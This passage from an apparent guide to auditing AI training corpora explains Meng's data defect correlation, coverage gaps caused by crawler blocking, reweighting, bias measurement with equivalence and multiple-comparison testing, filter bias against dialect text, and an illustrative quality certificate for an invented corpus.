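The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which is positive if items with the trait are more likely to be in the corpus. A covariance is the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of G is σ, and that of R, which is always 0 or 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives Meng's identity:

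error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, where "defect" refers to how the collection came about, not to a flaw in any document. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the data were collected. In the dialect example, f is 0.6, σ is 0.485 and ρ is 0.30, which gives the same 12 points as the coverage formula.

A random sample of n items has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to the error in the identity gives the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate as the whole collection:

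equivalent random sample = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. The polls in the final weeks together collected answers from perhaps 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Meng compared a large online survey with the election result and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in the survey. The 2.3 million answers were therefore about as informative as 400 random ones (0.01/0.99 × 1/0.005²).

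Even a correlation of 0.005 can shift a poll by far more than its stated margin of error. If the voters were evenly split, it would mean that 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. The poll would then put Trump at 47.5 percent instead of 50, with a stated margin of error of 0.06 points.

Now suppose a corpus holds 10 percent of its target population, and half of the target has some trait.

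| Correlation | Chance of being in the corpus, with and without the trait | Share with the trait in the corpus | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.03% and 9.97% | 50.15% | 111,000 |
| 0.01 | 10.3% and 9.7% | 51.5% | 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 11.5% and 8.5% | 57.5% | 44 |
| 0.1 | 13% and 7% | 65% | 11 |

With a correlation of 0.01, the corpus estimates the true share about as accurately as 1,100 random items would, whether it holds a million documents or ten billion. An inspector who reads 100,000 of those documents can measure the share in the corpus to within 0.3 points, but that share is 1.5 points away from the true one. A larger corpus has the same bias but a smaller stated margin of error, so it looks more trustworthy.

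Size does help when a collection holds nearly all of its target. Meng compares a dataset covering 80 percent of a population with a 1 percent random survey that 60 percent of people answer. The large dataset is more accurate unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as high as in the survey. A corpus of a parliament's laws that is missing only a few years could easily pass this test. We can't rely on the test for a web crawl, because it holds an unknown fraction of an unknown total.

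The identity is a weak checking tool because nobody can calculate ρ from the corpus. Every document in the corpus has an R of 1, so the corpus has no data on the missing documents to compare them with. Anyone who knew ρ, f and σ could calculate the error and subtract it. Meng could calculate the correlation for the election only because officials later counted the votes.

### Surveys with a known answer

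The US government's record of first COVID-19 vaccine doses is another such count. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys of American adults with this record for the first half of 2021.

| Survey | Answers | Source of respondents | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | A panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |
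| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | Households whose phone number or email address the Census Bureau had | 14 points |
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. Even allowing for a 5 percent error in the official record, the survey was 14 to 20 percentage points too high.

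The Facebook survey had too many educated people. Adults with no more than a high school education are 39 percent of the population but were 21 percent of the sample, even after its researchers adjusted for age and sex. Education can't be the whole explanation, because the Census survey adjusted for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence also contributed. Neither large survey asked about party or adjusted for whether people lived in rural areas.

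The Axios–Ipsos organisers put more effort into recruitment, for instance by giving tablets to people without internet access. In one round, only 21 of the 995 respondents were in this group, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three more surveys, small to medium in size, and two of them also missed the official figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the vaccination rate of people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine were off by more than chance could explain, and the median error was 9.8 points.

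The Facebook survey did even worse in India, where 40 percent of adults were active users, compared with 87 percent in the United States. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands*, found that it overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, so its 25,000 weekly responses were about as accurate as a random sample of two people. A telephone survey of 2,700 people was off by 14 points, making it about as accurate as a random sample of nine. The organisers had adjusted the Facebook sample for age and gender, but it was still 66 percent male and 74 percent college-educated, compared with 52 and 13 percent in the census.

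A web corpus resembles the Facebook survey more than the postal panel. It contains only documents that someone chose to publish, a crawler happened to reach and a filter did not remove. Bradley and colleagues found the survey's error by comparing its estimates with an official count, but no such count exists for most traits of a corpus.

### What web corpora leave out

Even a complete crawl of the web would miss people who don't write online. Hsia and colleagues found that 45 percent of American adults without a high school diploma had not used the internet in the previous month, compared with 3 percent of college graduates. The gap in writing is probably wider, because many people who read web pages never publish one. Languages that people mostly speak rather than write are missing for a similar reason. HPLT 3.0 covers nearly 200 of the roughly 7,000 languages that linguists count.

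Many sites are also missing. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) compared the domains that Common Crawl recorded between July and September 2026 with the number registered in five European countries. The crawls recorded 13.4 percent of German domains, 18.3 percent of Hungarian, 22.7 percent of Czech and 23.7 percent of Slovak ones. The Polish figure was 31.0 percent, after the researchers added older crawls and searched for further links. These figures exaggerate the amount of missing text, since many registered domains have little or nothing on them. But a domain counts as recorded even if the crawler took only a few of its pages.

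A growing number of sites block crawlers, usually with a robots.txt file that lists which crawlers may visit. Compliance is voluntary, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed. According to *terms.txt* (2026), these restrictions barely existed in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5 percent of the tokens in the corpora examined, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in September 2025, 9.5 percent of the top million websites blocked Common Crawl and 10.6 percent blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Among the top thousand, a quarter blocked OpenAI's training crawler.

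Coverage error depends on which sites block crawlers, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked this for 3,668 news outlets that a rating organisation had graded.

| News outlets | Share that block OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

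Suppose a target population contains equal numbers of outlets with high and low factual reporting, and a crawler that obeys every block tries to visit them all. It collects 44.6 percent of the high group and 96.3 percent of the low group, so the high group's share falls from 50 percent in the population to 32 percent in the crawl. By Meng's formula, this crawl of 70 percent of the outlets estimates that share about as accurately as a random sample of about seven outlets would. Real crawls are more complicated because they also contain pages from before the blocks and copies on other sites.

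The gap in blocking between politically mixed and partisan sites is recent. In September 2022, sites with politically mixed readers blocked Common Crawl about as often as sites with partisan readers (2.6 and 3.0 percent). By 2025, 18.5 percent of the mixed sites blocked OpenAI, compared with about 7 percent of the partisan ones, and the figures for Common Crawl were similar. We could therefore learn little about a corpus collected today from a comparison made in 2022.

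It is harder to show that blocking has changed the text that models train on. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the shift they observed toward partisan sources. They also found evidence against a general decline. In a random sample of a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl, the mix of languages and topics was close to that of the popular web, apart from more German and less adult content. The share of FineWeb's text that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly, from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since then. A corpus can match the popular web on topic and language and still be short of reliable news.

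Counting robots.txt files probably understates blocking, because a server can refuse a crawler that its robots.txt doesn't forbid. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested how sites respond to visitors that identify themselves as AI tools, and found that about a third of the sites refused at least one. When the refused tool was one that fetches pages at a user's request, 88 percent of refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not forbid that tool.

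Finally, developers remove pages themselves. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a 2021 study of C4, an older corpus built from Common Crawl, in which Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that C4's filters removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minorities. Filtering is the only source of coverage error that a developer can measure without outside data, as long as the removed pages still exist. The developer can treat the pool before filtering as the target and the filtered pool as the corpus, then compare a random sample of each to estimate how much the filter changed any trait of interest.

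### Measuring the gap

The best evidence of what a corpus lacks comes from a random sample of the target population, drawn without using the corpus. In the study of European domains, researchers did this for Slovakia by drawing 10,000 domains at random from the registry's published list of all 493,505. Common Crawl's list included 2,254 of these, and the researchers crawled the other 7,746 themselves. The share not on Common Crawl's list estimates m, and comparing the two groups gives the difference between covered and missing sites, which is everything the coverage formula needs. *Who sets the consent signal?* notes that the other four registries don't publish their lists, so the same check is not possible there.

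Other target populations also have lists to sample from. For published books, a checker could draw 300 titles at random from a national library's catalogue and search the corpus for each. If the corpus contains 210 of them, it covers 70 percent of the catalogue, plus or minus 5 points. Reading the 90 missing books and the 210 found would show whether the two groups differ in subject, dialect or date.

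Where no list of all pages exists, a checker can estimate their number by comparing two crawls. If each has a billion pages and they share 200 million, then each has found a fifth of the other's pages. If the crawls were independent, the total would be about five billion. But crawlers tend to follow the same links to the same well-known sites, so they overlap more than independent crawls would, and the estimate comes out too low. It also leaves out pages that neither crawler can reach, such as those behind a login.

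Even without a list of documents, inspectors can compare a corpus with proportions from a census or a count of speakers. If they can tell where a text comes from, the comparison can show that a region with 20 percent of a language's speakers supplies 5 percent of the text. It can't show what the missing writers would have written.

### Correcting the proportions

If outside figures show that some groups are too small, a developer or checker can *reweight* the data by multiplying each document's count by its group's share of the target divided by the group's share of the corpus. Suppose a corpus is 80 percent news and 20 percent forum posts, while the target is half of each. News then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and forum posts get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If 10 percent of the news and 40 percent of the posts are in dialect, the dialect share is 16 percent before weighting and 25 percent after.

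The corrected figure is right only if the forum posts in the corpus are like the missing ones. Suppose half of all forum posts are missing because their sites block crawlers, and 60 percent of the missing posts are in dialect. The true figure is then 30 percent, so reweighting has removed 9 of the 14 percentage points of error. Reweighting can't correct for a group with no documents in the corpus, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. It also reduces precision. By the usual approximation, a weighted sample of 1,000 documents from this corpus is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 640.

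Meng doubts that weighting can make up for an unknown selection process. The ideal weight is one over the chance that a document got into the data, and nobody knows that chance for web pages. If the estimated chance is a little too small for some rare group, that group's weight can become enormous. The Census survey still had an error after adjustment for education and race, which suggests the doubt is justified.

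Weighting a sample to match a known figure also makes that figure useless for checking the sample. In June 2021, one American polling group began adjusting its COVID-19 surveys to the official vaccination count. Its vaccination figure is therefore correct by design and can't be used to judge the quality of the survey. Likewise, a developer who has matched a corpus to a census by region can't cite the regional match as proof that the corpus is representative. The checker has to test a trait that wasn't used in the matching.

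Comparisons may be safer than totals. Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook survey was equivalent to a larger random sample when estimating changes over time or the gap between men and women than when estimating the overall rate, because errors common to both figures partly cancel. But this can't be relied on, since Bradley and colleagues found that the large American surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

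Whatever correction the developer makes, users need to know which target the corpus was measured against, which traits were compared, the source and date of the outside figures, and which groups are known to be missing. For the missing groups, reporting the range from the coverage formula is more honest than reporting a single corrected number.

### Enough of each kind

Many developers would object that a training corpus shouldn't be representative of anything. A survey estimates proportions, but a model learns from examples, and it may need a certain number of each kind however common that kind is. If one person in 10,000 speaks a language, a corpus of 100 billion tokens that matched the population would have only 10 million tokens in that language. A corpus that matched the web would also reproduce its spam. The Olmo 3 team repeated its mathematical pages to improve the finished model,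 not to reflect how much mathematics people write.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard treat this as a conflict between two of the meanings of "representative" that Kruskal and Mosteller list. In one, the sample mimics the population, and in the other, it includes every kind of item. They found both meanings in papers presenting new AI datasets. The second is easier to justify for training. The experiments with planted documents also suggest that the number of documents of a given kind can matter more than their share of the corpus.

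A claim of minimum coverage, such as "at least a million documents in this dialect," is much easier to check than a claim of representativeness. It concerns only the corpus, so a sample of the corpus can test it. If inspectors find 20 such documents among 10,000 drawn at random from a billion, then with 95 percent confidence the share is at least 0.13 percent, or 1.3 million documents. The checker needs an outside list of the dialects that matter, but not their true proportions. The number of sources also matters, because a million pages from one content farm cover much less of a dialect than a million from many writers.

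True proportions still matter for some purposes. Researchers who use a corpus to measure how a language is changing need to know whose writing it contains. Proportions also matter when people ask a model what is common or what most people think, since a model trained mostly on one group's writing may present that group's views as typical. A developer who aims for enough of each kind should therefore say so rather than call the result representative of the public.

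## Checking a claim that the corpus is unbiased

A corpus can contain plenty of text about every group and still describe some of them mostly with contempt. People who call a corpus unbiased usually mean that it has no such slant, but their claim is neither true nor false until they specify a measure, a comparison and a tolerance. The measure could be how often the documents mention a group, how much of the text about it is hostile, or which occupations it appears with. The comparison could be the group's share of the population, an equal split, or the figure for another group. The tolerance is the largest gap they will accept between the measured figure and the comparison.

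Article 10 of the EU AI Act, in the amended text on the European Commission's page, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures against any they find. It leaves providers to decide how to measure bias and how much of it may remain.

Two measures of gender bias can give opposite results for the same data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined the 2.1 million examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3. (Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.) Words for women were 7.7 percent more common than words for men, but a classifier labelled most mentions of 15 occupations as male.

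Whether a corpus passes also depends on the tolerance. If female words outnumber male ones by 7.7 percent, they make up 51.9 percent of gendered words, which passes with a tolerance of two points around an even split and fails with a tolerance of one. If the tolerance is a ratio, the result can also depend on which outcome is counted. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) adapts for auditing software, every group's selection rate must be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. Suppose 5 percent of the pages about one group are hostile, and 7 percent of those about another. The ratio of the hostile rates is 0.71, which fails, but the ratio of the non-hostile rates, 93 and 95 percent, is 0.98, which passes.

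### One corpus, two verdicts

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo model. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved up to 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. Their bias score is the distance between women's share of these words and 50 percent, averaged over the occupations in a sector. Healthcare support scored 0.01, an almost even split, and construction scored 0.37, a female share of about 13 percent. The table compares these shares with rounded US workforce figures.

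| Sector | Women's share in Dolma | Against an even split | Women's share of US workers | Against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | about 50% | Balanced | about 85% | 35 points too low |
| Construction | about 13% | 37 points too low | about 4% | 9 points too high |

Compared with an even split, the healthcare text is nearly balanced and the construction text is heavily skewed towards men. Compared with the American workforce, the healthcare text has too few women and the construction text has about three times too many. Someone who wants a model to describe the workforce accurately will prefer the labour statistics, and someone who doesn't want it to link jobs to gender at all will prefer the even split. Sampling can't settle which comparison is right. But a checker who chooses one after seeing the counts can produce either verdict, so the comparison has to be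 chosen beforehand.

### How many pages each group needs

Suppose the measure is the share of hostile pages, and the checker wants to tell a rate of 5 percent for one group from a rate of 6 percent for another. If the inspectors read n pages about each group, the standard error of the difference is

standard error = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

By convention, a difference is *significant* when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the two groups really have the same rate, this happens 5 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap (the test's *power*), the gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

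n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a rate of 5 percent from one of 6 percent takes 7.85 × 0.1039 / 0.0001, or about 8,150 pages per group. Telling 5 from 10 percent takes about 430 pages per group, and 5 from 5.5 percent about 31,000.

If a group appears in one document in a thousand, a simple random sample would need about eight million documents to include 8,150 about that group. The checker therefore has to search the whole corpus for the group and draw a random sample from the matches, which in effect makes the group its own stratum.

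If a study finds pages by searching for a group's name, its result describes only those pages. This matters especially when measuring hostility, because hostile writers often use a slur instead of the group's ordinary name. A search for ordinary names alone would miss many of the most hostile pages and make the corpus look less hostile than it is.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

Finding no significant difference between groups is weak evidence that a corpus is unbiased if the sample is small. With 300 pages per group, a test has only about an 8 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 6 percent, so it will usually miss the difference. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, make this criticism of insurance price audits. They add that very large samples have the opposite problem, because even a tiny gap well within acceptable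 limits becomes statistically significant.

A checker can test a claim that the corpus is unbiased with *equivalence testing*, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann introduced in 1987 for drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that two products act alike. The test assumes that the gap between two groups is at least as large as the tolerance, the limit set for an acceptable gap, and the data have to disprove this in both directions. In practice, the checker calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap and sees whether all of it lies inside the tolerance. This interval leaves a 5 percent risk on each side, and a true gap can be too large on only one side, so the risk of wrongly declaring the groups equivalent is at most 5 percent.

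Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. The table applies them to hostile pages with a tolerance of one percentage point, and a corpus fails if the whole interval lies outside that tolerance.

| Hostile pages, group A | Hostile pages, group B | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Ordinary test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 53 of 1,000 | −1.3 to 1.9 | Not significant | Insufficient information |
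| 500 of 10,000 | 530 of 10,000 | −0.2 to 0.8 | Not significant | Pass |
| 500 of 10,000 | 700 of 10,000 | 1.4 to 2.6 | Significant | Fail |
| 50,000 of 1 million | 51,000 of 1 million | 0.05 to 0.15 | Significant | Pass |

The ordinary test gives the same result in the first two rows, but only the second row supports the statement "within one point". In the last row, the test finds a significant difference that is too small to matter by the agreed standard.

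If both groups have a true rate of 5 percent, the checker needs about 8,140 pages from each for an 80 percent chance of a pass. If the true gap is half a point, which is within the tolerance, the number rises to about 24,600.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is within the tolerance, and requires the data to disprove it. This suits a regulator who must avoid false accusations, but a developer trying to prove fairness could most easily avoid a bad result by reading very little of the corpus. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses one test to certify a violation and another for screening, which aims to detect a gap just as it passes the limit.

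### More groups, more false alarms

Two genders and seven ethnic categories make 14 combinations. Adding five age bands and ten regions makes 700, and at 8,150 pages for each combination, inspectors would have to read 5.7 million pages. Many combinations won't have enough text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of about 103,000 English web documents for mentions of people from 17 world regions. Only ten regions reached the study's minimum of 50 sentences. If 5 percent of the text about a region were hostile, 50 sentences would contain two or three hostile ones.

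Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a checker makes 20 independent comparisons in a corpus with no real gaps, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance level among the tests, so each uses a threshold of 0.25 percent. Detecting the gap between 5 and 6 percent then takes about 15,500 pages per group instead of 8,150.

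The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. The checker sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/20 of 5 percent, the second with 2/20, and so on. The largest p-value below its limit counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones. On average, at most 5 percent of such findings are false. Gadhia and colleagues used this method on stories a model had written about men and women. The correction raised the p-value for one difference, in how varied the wording was, from 0.039 to 0.065, so they didn't count it.

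A developer who claims that *every* group is within one point has to pass all the equivalence tests, so adding groups doesn't increase the risk of a false certificate, but it makes a correct one harder to get. If an unbiased corpus has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it passes all of them about 1 percent of the time. Raising the chance of passing all 20 to 80 percent takes about 16,600 pages per group in each comparison.

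### How a large image collection portrays people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) avoided sampling error by labelling the whole collection, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. Software located the people in the images, and three AI models labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity of a sample of them. The researchers trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed, then used them to label all 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to judge.

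The researchers then collected the images whose captions contain any of 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole collection.

| Apparent group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
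| East Asian | −22% |

Among non-neutral captions, 40 percent of those with Middle Eastern people were negative in tone, compared with 33 percent for men and 21 percent for women.

With counts this large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the labels and the word list. A caption with a crime word may belong to a picture of a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, so the table doesn't show how often the collection presents someone as a criminal. Ethnicity is also hard to judge from a photograph. Agreement between two human annotators was only 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the classifier's agreement with them was 0.64. Random mislabelling would usually shrink the differences between groups, so it is unlikely to explain a threefold excess by itself. The excess could come from a classifier that relies on context, for example by labelling people in war photographs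 as Middle Eastern.

### Filters that remove some groups' writing

A corpus can be biased in how its text describes a group, and filters can also create bias by removing what the group's members write. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use, in 12 open corpora. A dialect detector labeled between 0.0009 and 0.18 percent of the documents in each corpus as African American Language. They call this underrepresentation compared with US demographics, but that comparison is debatable, because not all Black Americans use the dialect and those who do may write differently online.

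Comparing the same corpus before and after filtering is more informative. C4's curators dropped every page that contained a word on a block list. This removed 8 percent of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37 percent of the documents that the detector assigned to African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604).

The filter also removed many offensive pages, as its makers intended. Three native speakers of the dialect judged a smaller share of the remaining texts to be stereotyped or inappropriate, so C4 improved on one measure of bias while it got worse on another. However, their agreement on which texts were stereotyped was no better than chance, with a score of −0.02.

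Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters on web pages in African American Language and in mainstream American English, and 13 of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. This result is weaker than it looks because many of those pages may have been mislabeled. The researchers used pages to which the detector assigned a probability of at least 80 percent. When native speakers read C4 texts in that range, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third, and many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. If the same is true of the test pages, some of the filters may have been removing junk rather than text in the dialect.

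*AboutMe* (2024) avoids using the detector. It relies on what website owners write about themselves on their "about" pages, including their social roles and locations, to check whose sites ten common filters remove.

Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters on sentences that mention particular groups. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a word list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8 percent of those about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about people described as cisgender (not transgender). These percentages don't show which group loses a larger share of all its sentences. If the four filters together flagged 2 percent of all sentences about transgender people and 4 percent of those about cisgender people, the word list would remove 1.5 percent of the first group and 1.9 percent of the second. Two students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 percent of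 the ones the filters flagged. That figure doesn't describe the whole corpus either, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

### Why a toxicity classifier can be biased

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. If the labellers don't know a dialect, they may mistake its ordinary words for insults, or not realise that its speakers use an old slur as a friendly name for each other. The classifier then learns to treat the dialect as a sign of toxicity. Quality classifiers can go wrong in a similar way because they learn from chosen examples of good text. Filters that use Wikipedia and a collection of popular web pages as their examples tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

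A classifier that makes more errors on one group's text can bias an audit as well as a corpus. Suppose 5 percent of the pages by each of two groups are hostile, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the hostile pages in both. It wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless pages in mainstream English and 3 percent of those in a dialect. It will then flag 5.45 percent of all the mainstream pages and 7.35 percent of all the dialect pages, a gap of almost two points even though the true rates are equal. A larger sample makes this false gap more statistically significant. The auditor has to correct for the classifier's errors separately in each group, using labels from people who know the dialect.

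### How well the corpus predicts the model

Bias in a corpus is a separate quantity from bias in a model trained on it. Girrbach and colleagues measured how closely the two match. They took about 2,300 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", and calculated the share of women in the images with each word in the caption. They then measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated each word with women or men. In a linear fit, the share of women explained 57 to 71 percent of the variation across words in CLIP's associations, depending on the test images. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, it explained about 64 percent. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because there were too few examples.

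These percentages measure how well the corpus predicts which words lean most towards men, not how far the model leans overall. A model that moved every word ten points further towards men would fit a straight line just as well. Thaler and colleagues found an average bias score of 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the text that OLMo wrote before fine-tuning, so the model exaggerated the imbalance. After fine-tuning, the final version scored 0.25 again, but it over-represented women in most occupations. Part of the change could come from the prompts, since the researchers gave the untuned model sentences to complete and asked the tuned ones questions.

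Gadhia and colleagues found a similar shift in Olmo 3. They asked it for stories about workers without specifying the workers' gender, and the odds of a female character were 3.14 times as high after all the fine-tuning stages as before. If half the characters had been women at the start, that increase would raise the share to 76 percent. Neither the small surplus of female words in the fine-tuning data nor the male majority in its occupations explains the change. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women.

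Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured bias by whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. Word pairs that occur together in the corpus tended to produce matching preferences in the model. These preferences appeared early, within about the first 7 percent of training for one model, and fine-tuning changed them little. These findings are compatible with the other two studies, because a model can write about more women and still rank occupations in the same stereotyped order.

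One study compared ten models trained on the same data that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their overall scores varied by 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. The appearance score comes from only 72 sentence pairs, so that range amounts to 14 pairs. Still, no audit of the shared corpus could have predicted which of the ten models would do worst.

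Changing the data also had mixed effects. When developers kept only the tenth of the documents that a quality classifier ranked highest, the bias score on one test rose by 3.7 points for one corpus and fell by 1.9 for another.

### Testing only the model

Auditing a corpus for bias is a waste of effort if the goal is to support a claim about what a model writes, such as the one in the US government's guidance on unbiased AI. Users never see the training documents, the same corpus can produce models with different biases, and fine-tuning can reverse an imbalance. Even a corpus that passes every equivalence test is only indirect evidence that the model is fair.

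Tests of a model can also miss bias. Yahia and colleagues also used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Two of their models tended strongly to choose particular answer letters. Because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, this tendency pushes the bias score towards zero, and the scores were near zero for models that showed clear bias on other tests. A model's answers also depend on the prompts, and no test can include every possible prompt.

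A test of the finished model also comes after the developer has paid for the training, and it doesn't identify the cause of any bias it finds. Gadhia and colleagues could trace the shift towards female characters only because the Allen Institute had released the model at every stage, along with its data. Without such records, a developer who finds a bias can't tell whether to change the web pages, the filter or the fine-tuning examples.

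Checking the corpus is most useful when a filter has removed a group's writing. Developers who test their model only in mainstream English won't notice that it misreads African American Language. If they count the pages the filter removed from each dialect, they will know before training to test for this, and they can still restore them.

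## Writing the certificate

A certificate is the written statement of what a check found. Most people who rely on it never see the sample or the inspectors' notes, so they know only what the author wrote. The sentence "98 percent of our data is clean" could be based on 4,000 random documents that two trained readers checked, or on 50 that an engineer skimmed.

### A filled-in example

In its guide, the AICPA distinguishes the entries an auditor samples, those the auditor examines in full, and those the auditor leaves untested because a material error there seems unlikely. Checking a few odd entries only to see whether those are wrong isn't sampling, because the result isn't meant to apply to the rest. Someone checking a corpus needs the same distinctions, because a sample gives an upper bound, a full search gives an exact count of whatever the search can recognise, and unexamined material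 gives neither.

The table is a certificate for Lantern, an invented corpus of ten billion documents.

| Item | Entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Lantern 2.1, final training mix, frozen on 2 November 2026, fingerprint attached | Any other version has a different fingerprint |
| Draw | An outside auditor drew 4,000 documents at random, using a public random number from 4 November. Nobody drew any other sample | The supplier could not choose the documents |
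| Defect | Spam or unreadable text under the attached rulebook, version 3, counted by document | Another definition would give another rate |
| Inspectors | Two trained readers, the second rechecking whatever the first flagged. They caught 180 of 200 known defects that the auditor had mixed in unmarked | Readers miss things |
| Counts | 88 of the 4,000 were defective, and the supplier produced all 4,000 | Anyone can redo the calculation |
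| Result | At most 3.2 percent defective, with 95 percent confidence. The tolerable rate, agreed beforehand, was 4 percent | |
| Searched in full | Software compared every document's address with a list of 1.2 million spam sites, dated 1 November, and found no matches | Covers only sites on the list |
| Coverage | 112 of 400 random domains from the national registry have a page in the corpus, so at least 24 percent do, with 95 percent confidence | Needs a list from outside the corpus |
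| Not examined | Truth of statements, personal data, copyright, slant against any group, planted documents, the behaviour of any model | Readers would otherwise assume that somebody had looked |

The auditor calculated the 3.2 percent from two limits. With 88 defects in 4,000 documents, the exact upper bound on the defect rate at 97.5 percent confidence is 2.70 percent. In a test on 200 documents with known defects, the readers caught 90 percent, so the lower bound on their catch rate at 97.5 percent confidence is 85.0 percent. Dividing 2.70 by 0.850 gives 3.2 percent, or about 318 million documents. Each limit has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, so the result holds with at least 95 percent confidence. If the auditor had assumed that the readers missed nothing, the bound at 95 percent confidence would have been 2.6 percent.

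The correction relies on 200 known defects from the previous version of Lantern. If spammers have since learned to write better prose, the readers now miss a larger share of defects than they did in the test. The author should therefore say where the known defects came from.

If the supplier had failed to produce some of the 4,000 documents, the author would have to state how many were missing and why. The PCAOB expects auditors to consider whether the reason for a missing item raises doubts about management's honesty. The same question arises when a supplier can't find documents in a corpus it froze two days earlier.

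For the coverage entry, the auditor also looked at who runs the 400 sampled sites. News outlets and public bodies run 28 of the 112 sites that are in the corpus (25 percent) and 29 of the 288 that are missing (10 percent). They run about 14 percent of the whole registry sample, so their share is about 11 points higher among the covered sites. The certificate's author can't honestly call Lantern representative of the national web, but can report how much of the registry it covers and that it over-represents news outlets and public bodies.

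Now suppose the supplier's brochure describes Lantern as "high-quality, representative data". The table compares what the two authors have committed themselves to.

| If someone finds | Author of the certificate | Author of the brochure |
|---|---|---|
| One spam page | Has already allowed for up to 318 million | Can call it an exception |
| 200 defects in a new random sample of 4,000, under the same rulebook | Was almost certainly wrong | Can dispute what "high-quality" means |
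| Only 50 of 400 new random domains in the corpus | Was almost certainly wrong | Never named a target population |
| A page with an invented statistic | Disclosed that nobody checked for this | Let readers assume that somebody had |
| A delivered copy with another fingerprint | Made no claim about that copy | Named no version |

The brochure sounds stronger, but no sample could prove it wrong.

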